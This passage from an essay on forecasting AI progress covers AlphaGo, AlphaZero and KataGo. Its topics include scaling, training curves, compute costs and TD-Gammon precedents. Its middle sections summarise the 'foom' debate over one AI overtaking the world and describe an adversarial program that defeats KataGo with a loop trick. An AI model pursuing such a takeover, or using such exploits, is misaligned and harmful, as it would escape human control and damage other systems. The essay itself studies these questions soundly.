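DeepMind's programs do not fit the trend either. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had networks up to a hundred times smaller than the law recommends for the computation used to train them. Neumann and Gros suggest two possible explanations. The law may not apply to larger games and differently designed networks, or DeepMind may have trained networks that were too small for too long and could have had stronger programs in the same time. The long, nearly flat ends of DeepMind's curves fit the second explanation, because in Connect Four and Pentago the best use of a fixed amount of computation was to stop training well before a network had finished improving. But a smaller network runs faster during a game, which matters when play is timed.

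An outsider can't use the size of the training loss in place of ratings. Neumann and Gros compared their networks' outputs with a perfect solver's and found that the error predicted playing strength poorly.

### Smooth ratings and sudden skills

A rating measures a program's overall strength, so it may rise smoothly while the program gains and loses particular skills. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for such skills inside a network they trained for a million steps. The concepts they looked for included parts of Stockfish 8's evaluation function, such as material, mobility and king safety, and 116 others, such as whether one side has a fork.

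For each concept, they took about 100,000 positions from human games and fitted a simple formula that predicts the concept's value from the network's internal numbers. They did this separately at each of the network's 20 blocks and at many points in training, and tested each formula on new positions. For most of Stockfish's concepts, the score was

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

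A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

Many concepts began to appear around step 32,000, less than half an hour into training at the pace of AlphaZero's 2017 chess run. The score for Stockfish's overall evaluation was very low until step 16,000, was above 0.75 in the middle of the network by step 64,000, and leveled off at 128,000. The network's choice of opening moves also changed rapidly in this period, which is separate evidence of an important change. Early on, the network judged positions mainly by material, and king safety and mobility became important only later.

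Whether this change counts as sudden depends on the scale. It took up about a tenth of the million steps, and a forecaster tracking elapsed time would have had minutes of warning. But training increased eightfold between step 16,000 and step 128,000, and on a logarithmic scale of computation, like the one Jones used for Hex, the change looks like steep but ordinary progress.

McGrath and colleagues found the same pattern in a second training run, so the timing was not an accident of one set of random weights. They caution that the network may represent a concept in a form that a simple formula misses, which could be why they never managed to predict several pawn concepts. A good prediction also doesn't prove that the network uses the concept to choose its moves.

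Three hours into its three-day training run, AlphaGo Zero grabbed stones like a human beginner. After 19 hours, it had a basic grasp of territory, influence and which groups would live. But it understood ladders only much later, though human beginners learn them in one of their first lessons. In a ladder, one player threatens to capture a group at every move, and the other escapes each time by adding one stone. The chase runs diagonally across the board until the group meets the edge and dies, or reaches a friendly stone and is saved.

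Tian and colleagues tested ELF OpenGo on 100 ladder positions throughout training. Its ladder play generally improved while the learning rate stayed the same, got worse each time the team reduced the rate, and then recovered. The program never fully mastered ladders, even with four times the usual search. Tian and colleagues suspect the cause is the network's design. It is built to recognize local patterns, but the outcome of a ladder may depend on a stone on the far side of the board. Wu avoided the problem by adding an input to KataGo's network that marks which stones an opponent could capture in a ladder.

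Rare ideas can take even longer to appear. In 2019 Wu's team trained KataGo for a week on one famous problem from a Japanese collection of 1713, which earlier programs had almost completely failed to understand. KataGo already played ordinary games at about ELF OpenGo's level. During training it kept switching between lines that human analysts had found, and it found one of the strangest moves in the accepted solution only in the last few days. That discovery would hardly have changed its rating in ordinary games. Jane Street lists it as an open question how reliably another run would give the same results.

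## Separating what self-play hid from what could have been known

DeepMind published the training curves of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero only after the programs were finished, so no outsider could have extrapolated from them beforehand. But some of the reasons for the programs' success had been in print for twenty years, though even DeepMind did not know others.

### What backgammon had already shown

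By the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM had done for backgammon much of what AlphaGo Zero later did for Go. His program Neurogammon learned from recorded expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. His later program, TD-Gammon, started from random weights and learned by playing against itself. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a version that was given only the number of checkers on each point of the board. After 200,000 games, it played about as well as Neurogammon. When Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-designed inputs, TD-Gammon became stronger than any earlier program.

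TD-Gammon learned by the temporal-difference method that KnightCap later used, adjusting its estimate for each position towards the estimates that followed. At the end of a game, it used the actual result instead of the next estimate.

TD-Gammon came close to the best humans in three sets of games:

| Version | Games against top players | Net points lost | Loss per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 51 | 13 | 0.25 |
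| 2.0 (1992) | 38 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 2.1 (by 1995) | 40 | 1 | 0.03 |

TD-Gammon also changed how people played backgammon. For 30 years, experts had opened with a risky move called slotting when they rolled 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1. After TD-Gammon's analysis favored a different move, slotting almost disappeared from tournaments.

Tesauro himself gave several reasons to doubt that chess and Go would be as easy as backgammon. Dice take a backgammon program into positions it would not have chosen. Without dice, a program that plays itself may see only a narrow range of positions and develop a terrible strategy that works only against itself, as researchers had already seen in checkers and Go. Backgammon games also end even if both sides play at random, while in some other games random players could keep repeating positions without finishing. In backgammon, simple rules such as "exposed checkers are bad"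 are enough to play better than a human beginner, whereas in chess and Go the value of a piece depends more on the pieces around it.

In 1996 Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair of Brandeis University went further in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, replacing Tesauro's learning method with a much cruder one. They added random noise to a network's 3,980 weights and played the altered network against the original. If the altered network won clearly, they moved the original's weights 5 percent of the way towards it. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40 percent of its games against a strong public program. They concluded that TD-Gammon owed its success mainly to backgammon itself, where a lucky roll can reverse a game even late in play. They also noted that nobody had repeated the success in another game. Tesauro answered that their players were far weaker than his and did not justify strong conclusions.

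Some of these objections never applied to Go. Like backgammon, Go has no draws when komi is 7.5. Random Go games also end, which is why programs could use random playouts. Tesauro had suggested making up for the lack of dice by starting from random positions or choosing moves with some randomness. Giraffe later did the first and AlphaGo Zero the second. The remaining objection, that Go positions are harder to judge, was serious for a network with 40 hidden units but much weaker by the end of 2014, when deep networks were predicting more than half of experts' moves.

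TD-Gammon was good evidence that a program could teach itself to play a game at championship level, and most of the known obstacles in Go had possible remedies. But twenty years of poor results in other games were evidence that self-play might not work in Go. Neither side had tested a large network that learned from its own tree search over millions of games.

Evidence from Go itself came later, when the *Nature* paper of January 2016 showed that a day of self-play made AlphaGo's policy network much stronger. In May 2017, Okun reported from the Ke Jie match that AlphaGo Master's networks had trained on games its predecessors had played against themselves. David Silver told the audience that these games were now the best data available. The predecessors had learned from human games, so this did not prove that a program could learn without them. But anyone who heard the talk could have known,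 five months before the AlphaGo Zero paper, that DeepMind no longer needed people to supply better games.

### Computing power, money and AlphaGo Zero

In 2018 the AI company OpenAI estimated that the computing used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero. It measured computing in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. Where possible, its researchers counted the operations in the network and multiplied by the number of training examples. Otherwise they worked from the hardware. AlexNet trained for about five and a half days on two graphics processors, each capable of 0.00158 petaflops, and they assumed it used a third of that speed:

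2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.006 petaflop/s-days

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives the figure for AlphaGo Zero as 1,860. OpenAI aimed for accuracy within a factor of two or three, and an error of that size hardly matters in a rise this large.

OpenAI found that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs doubled every 3.4 months after 2012, compared with about every two years before. The 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero is about 18 doublings, which would have taken about 36 years at the older rate. Forecasters who assumed that computing power would keep growing at its historical pace therefore had reason to expect results like AlphaGo Zero's much later.

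But it is doubtful that AlphaGo Zero was part of a trend that anyone could have extended. It used about 24 times as much computation as the next largest system in OpenAI's published calculations, Google's neural translation program, which used 79 petaflop/s-days. The research group Epoch AI later fitted trends to a larger collection of systems. Including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero made little difference to the typical growth rate but made the data much noisier. Among record-setting systems, the trend line fitted much better without them. One of the researchers said he was sympathetic to the view that the two programs were off-trend.

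They were off-trend because DeepMind was willing to spend so much. According to Carey, the price of computing falls tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so it fell by a factor of 18 at most in the five years between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. The rest of the increase, a factor of at least 17,000, came from using more chips, using them better and running them for longer. Carey estimates that AlphaGo Zero's computing cost about $10 million, including preliminary runs. The estimate is rough, partly because DeepMind also used the hardware for other projects.

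A forecaster could look up the price of chips but not DeepMind's budget. The public clues were that Google owned the company, that it had used 50 graphics processors for a Go network in 2014, and that by 2016 Google was making its own chips. These clues were reason to allow for a very large project, as Brundage argued, but not to predict a particular date.

More computing also can't explain the whole improvement. During play, AlphaGo Master used a tenth of the computation that AlphaGo Lee had used, and it was much stronger. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, says in *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026) that by 2020 KataGo had cut the computing needed to train a strong self-taught program by a factor of 40. He is not certain that KataGo is stronger than AlphaGo Zero, so the programs may not be exactly comparable. Still, a forecast based on computing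 alone would have left out this reduction, which is equivalent to more than five doublings of computing power.

### How wide the human range looked

Some evidence for Brundage's idea that human players fall within a narrow range of strength was public before AlphaGo. According to computer-go.info, the weakest professionals were less than three stones below the strongest.

Professionals usually start as children and train for years to gain those last few stones of strength. The time a person takes to improve is a poor guide to how long a program will take, though it was natural to think a program would need years as well.

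The band looks wider on other measures. Crazy Stone beat 9 dan professionals with a four-stone handicap, which puts it about three and a half ranks below them. On DeepMind's Elo scale, Lee Sedol was 1,586 points above Crazy Stone, or almost seven ranks at 230 points each. Assuming steady progress, a forecaster using the handicap games would have expected programs to close the gap in about half the time expected by a forecaster using the ratings, and in 2015 there was no good way to choose between the two measures.

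The narrow band explains why Ke Jie's defeat came so soon after the first win over a professional, but not why programs reached professional strength in 2015 instead of 2020. By Grace's estimate, programs took more than 30 years to cross the whole human range.

### Whether the human games helped

Before AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind did not know what would happen if it left out human games. The morning after the first game in Seoul, Hassabis told The Verge, in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*, that he thought AlphaGo could learn entirely from self-play and that the team would try it in the next few months. He expected training to take longer, perhaps a few months, and did not expect the change to make the program stronger.

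Hassabis was right that it would work, but wrong about how long it would take and how strong the program would become. AlphaGo Zero needed 36 hours to pass the version he was watching that week, and it became stronger than every version that had learned from people. Outsiders such as Brundage had also treated the question as open.

A version of TD-Gammon without expert knowledge matched a backgammon program trained on expert games, and Tesauro wrote that learning without human teachers could free a program from their mistakes. This hinted at what self-play might do in Go, but evidence from one game with dice could not settle the question.

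AlphaGo Zero did not completely settle whether human games do lasting harm, either. DeepMind compared it with a network trained only on human games, whose training data could never improve. A better test would train two identical programs by self-play for equally long, one starting from human games and the other from random weights. AlphaGo Master started from human games and finished 327 Elo points below AlphaGo Zero, but it also had different inputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the human games. AlphaGo Zero's result shows that human games were unnecessary, but it is weaker evidence that they were a handicap.

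### One method, three games and a dispute about speed

AlphaGo Zero revived a 2008 argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", a scenario in which one AI system improves so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson expected capable AI to need a lot of accumulated knowledge and many specialized parts, built by many firms. Yudkowsky thought a better basic design could matter more than all of that.

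Yudkowsky counts AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017). The program had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and become stronger. It was simpler than its predecessors and came from one laboratory that had pulled far ahead of everyone else. Go programs had also gone from nowhere near beating a professional to far beyond human level in two years, without any program redesigning itself. Yudkowsky adds that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

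Hanson had already answered a similar claim after the first AlphaGo results. In *How Different AGI Software*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he compares a Go program to one firm's product, which a small team with a secret idea can improve a lot at once. A nation's economy grows more steadily because it combines thousands of products, and Hanson thinks AI that can do nearly all human work would be more like a national economy. He asks people who disagree to collect data on many software projects and show that some kinds of AI make unusually large jumps.

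When Yudkowsky brought up AlphaGo Zero, Hanson replied that it was one more simple, general tool, like methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Programmers already had many such tools and still had to combine them in complicated ways to do most jobs, so he thought finding another was little evidence either way.

The facts support Yudkowsky about design. AlphaZero used almost the same settings in chess, shogi and Go, which would be hard to explain if each game needed its own expert knowledge. However, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so no single program learned to play all three.

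AI Impacts asks whether AlphaZero was a jump in the ability of one system to play several games, and whether anyone had been working on that. Researchers had held general game-playing competitions since 2005, in which programs received the rules of an unfamiliar game and had minutes to prepare. AlphaZero had hours on thousands of chips, so the competition results do not form a trend that it can be measured against.

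DeepMind's lead over other laboratories was shorter than Yudkowsky's argument might suggest. He thought others could not build AlphaGo Zero because they lacked either Google's chips or DeepMind's expertise. Within two years, Facebook had its own superhuman program, and so did projects led by volunteers and by one programmer at a trading firm. That fits Hanson's view that ideas spread, but the test is imperfect because DeepMind had published its method. A company that kept such a method secret might have stayed ahead longer.

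Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with Yudkowsky in a written debate in 2021. He argued that big jumps happen where few people have been trying. As a technology becomes valuable, more people work on it, they find the easy improvements sooner, and progress becomes smoother. On this view, AlphaGo could jump ahead because little effort had gone into Go programs.

Christiano estimated that Go programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. AlphaGo Fan was four or five stones stronger than the programs of 2012, so he did not think it was far ahead of schedule. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 Elo points above the 2012 programs, which at 200 points a year is 16 years of progress in five. After allowing for better hardware and inflated self-play ratings, he concluded that AlphaGo Zero was probably 10 years ahead of schedule.

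Yudkowsky had also given a figure of ten years in January 2016, but he had applied it to AlphaGo Fan. The two men agreed more about DeepMind's progress by the end of 2017 than about what it implied for other kinds of AI.

Yudkowsky objected that Christiano might have chosen to measure progress in stones because that made past progress look smooth. Christiano replied that he was using "stone" to mean a fixed number of Elo points, and that the graph he relied on was older than AlphaGo. His reply answers the objection about hindsight, but it's still uncertain how many points a stone is worth near the top level of play.

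The three games allow a rough test of Christiano's rule. In chess, where hundreds of people had been improving engines for decades, AlphaZero led Stockfish by 52 to 100 rating points. In shogi, which had fewer programmers, it led Elmo by about 400. In Go, where one or two people had written most of the programs, AlphaGo on a single machine led Crazy Stone by 961. The leads are in the order the rule predicts. But draws shrink rating differences in chess, and Go was also the hardest to evaluate by hand, so the amount of effort may not be the main cause.

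Christiano's rule would have been useful in 2015. Anyone could see that very small teams were writing Go programs and, after December 2014, that a Google company had also started working on Go. These facts made a jump more likely, though they did not show how large it would be.

The record of forecasts also weakens the claim that AlphaGo astonished everyone who had thought about it. On the day before the match, the forecast chance of AlphaGo beating Lee was 65 percent on Good Judgment Open and 64 percent on Metaculus, another prediction site. In 2021 Yudkowsky incorrectly recalled that expert forecasters had given it a 20 percent chance. An earlier Metaculus question was whether a program would beat a top player during 2016. The typical answer was about 30 percent before the Fan Hui announcement and about 90 percent afterwards. Hassabis had already hinted at a breakthrough when that question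 opened, so even the 30 percent forecast was not made in complete ignorance.

### What self-play concealed

Okun also reported the handicaps DeepMind had measured between its programs. AlphaGo Fan could give the best earlier programs four stones, AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan three, and AlphaGo Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee. Adding those ten stones to the earlier programs' 6 dan puts AlphaGo Master at a notional 16 dan, seven stones above a top professional on computer-go.info's scale. In 2026 Shin Jinseo needed two stones to win his match with KataGo. The conditions favored Shin, but they are unlikely to account for the five-stone difference.

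Silver had warned that the handicaps might not carry over to games against people. Professionals suggested that AlphaGo plays safe when ahead, so a version that receives three stones may let its opponent catch up.

People could not easily correct these estimates by watching the games. After AlphaGo's second win in Seoul, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that its games tended to look evenly matched to human observers until it won. He later added that the way it lost game four partly invalidated his argument. Observers had overlooked AlphaGo's advantage in some positions, and the program itself failed to detect a mistake it had made in another.

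The clearest example of a hidden weakness became public in 2022, when Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It eventually won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although ordinary amateurs could beat it.

In its main trick, the attacker gets KataGo to surround a small group with a closed loop of stones, then surrounds that loop from outside. KataGo treats the loop as safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games in 2023 without computer help during play.

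Elo ratings can't describe these results, because a single number for each player can't represent a circle in which each player beats the next. A score of 97 percent would put the attacker 604 points above KataGo, which is far above any human. But amateurs beat the attacker, and KataGo beats any human who doesn't know the trick. KataGo's rating measures how well it does against opponents who play more or less as it does, and such opponents almost never build the loop.

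KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested that defense, along with training KataGo repeatedly against new attackers and replacing its network with a different type. Some of the defenses stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with other versions of the same loop.

Nobody could have predicted this particular weakness from a rating or a training curve. But Pollack and Blair had described the general danger in the 1990s, when they warned that a program might learn only a narrow part of a game and remain vulnerable to other programs or human experts. People who concluded from this that self-play could not produce a champion were wrong, but the warning was correct. A program can be far stronger than any human in normal play and still have weaknesses that never show up when it plays itself.

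### The Go precedent and language models

Since 2025, researchers have debated how far AlphaGo Zero's success applies to language models trained by reinforcement learning. In this training, a model writes out its reasoning for a problem in small pieces of text called tokens, and a program checks the final answer. Every token in the solution then becomes more likely if the answer is right and less likely if it is wrong.

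In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1-Zero, a model trained in this way without human-written examples of reasoning. Its score on a set of problems from a US high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it had first learned from an enormous amount of human text, so the "Zero" applies only to the last stage of training. Its reasoning was also hard to read and mixed languages, a problem that doesn't arise with a Go program because nobody has to read its calculations. DeepSeek added some written examples when it trained the next version.

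DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search but could not make it work well at scale. A model can continue a text in far more ways than a player can continue a game of Go. DeepSeek also found it difficult to train a network to judge half-finished reasoning, the same evaluation problem that held back Go programs until 2015.

Later that year, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University questioned whether reinforcement learning teaches language models anything new. Trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models solved more problems when given many attempts. This suggests that training had mostly made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, whereas AlphaGo Zero went far beyond its starting point. The finding applies to the models and training methods of early 2025, not necessarily to later ones.

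Jang takes AlphaGo as a guide to how more general systems might learn, but he points out an important difference. According to the description of his 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Eric Jang*, the simplest form of reinforcement learning has to work out which of more than 100,000 tokens led to the right answer, whereas AlphaGo's tree search suggests a better choice at every move.

The simple method is essentially the one DeepMind used in 2015 for the second stage of AlphaGo Fan, when it rewarded every move in a won game. AlphaGo Zero instead learned its moves from targets produced by its search. In a game of 150 moves, it gets up to 150 corrections to its move choices as well as the final result, while a language model trained by the simple method gets one reward for its whole answer. Anyone who uses AlphaGo Zero's three days of training to predict how fast a language model will improve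 has to explain what will replace those corrections.
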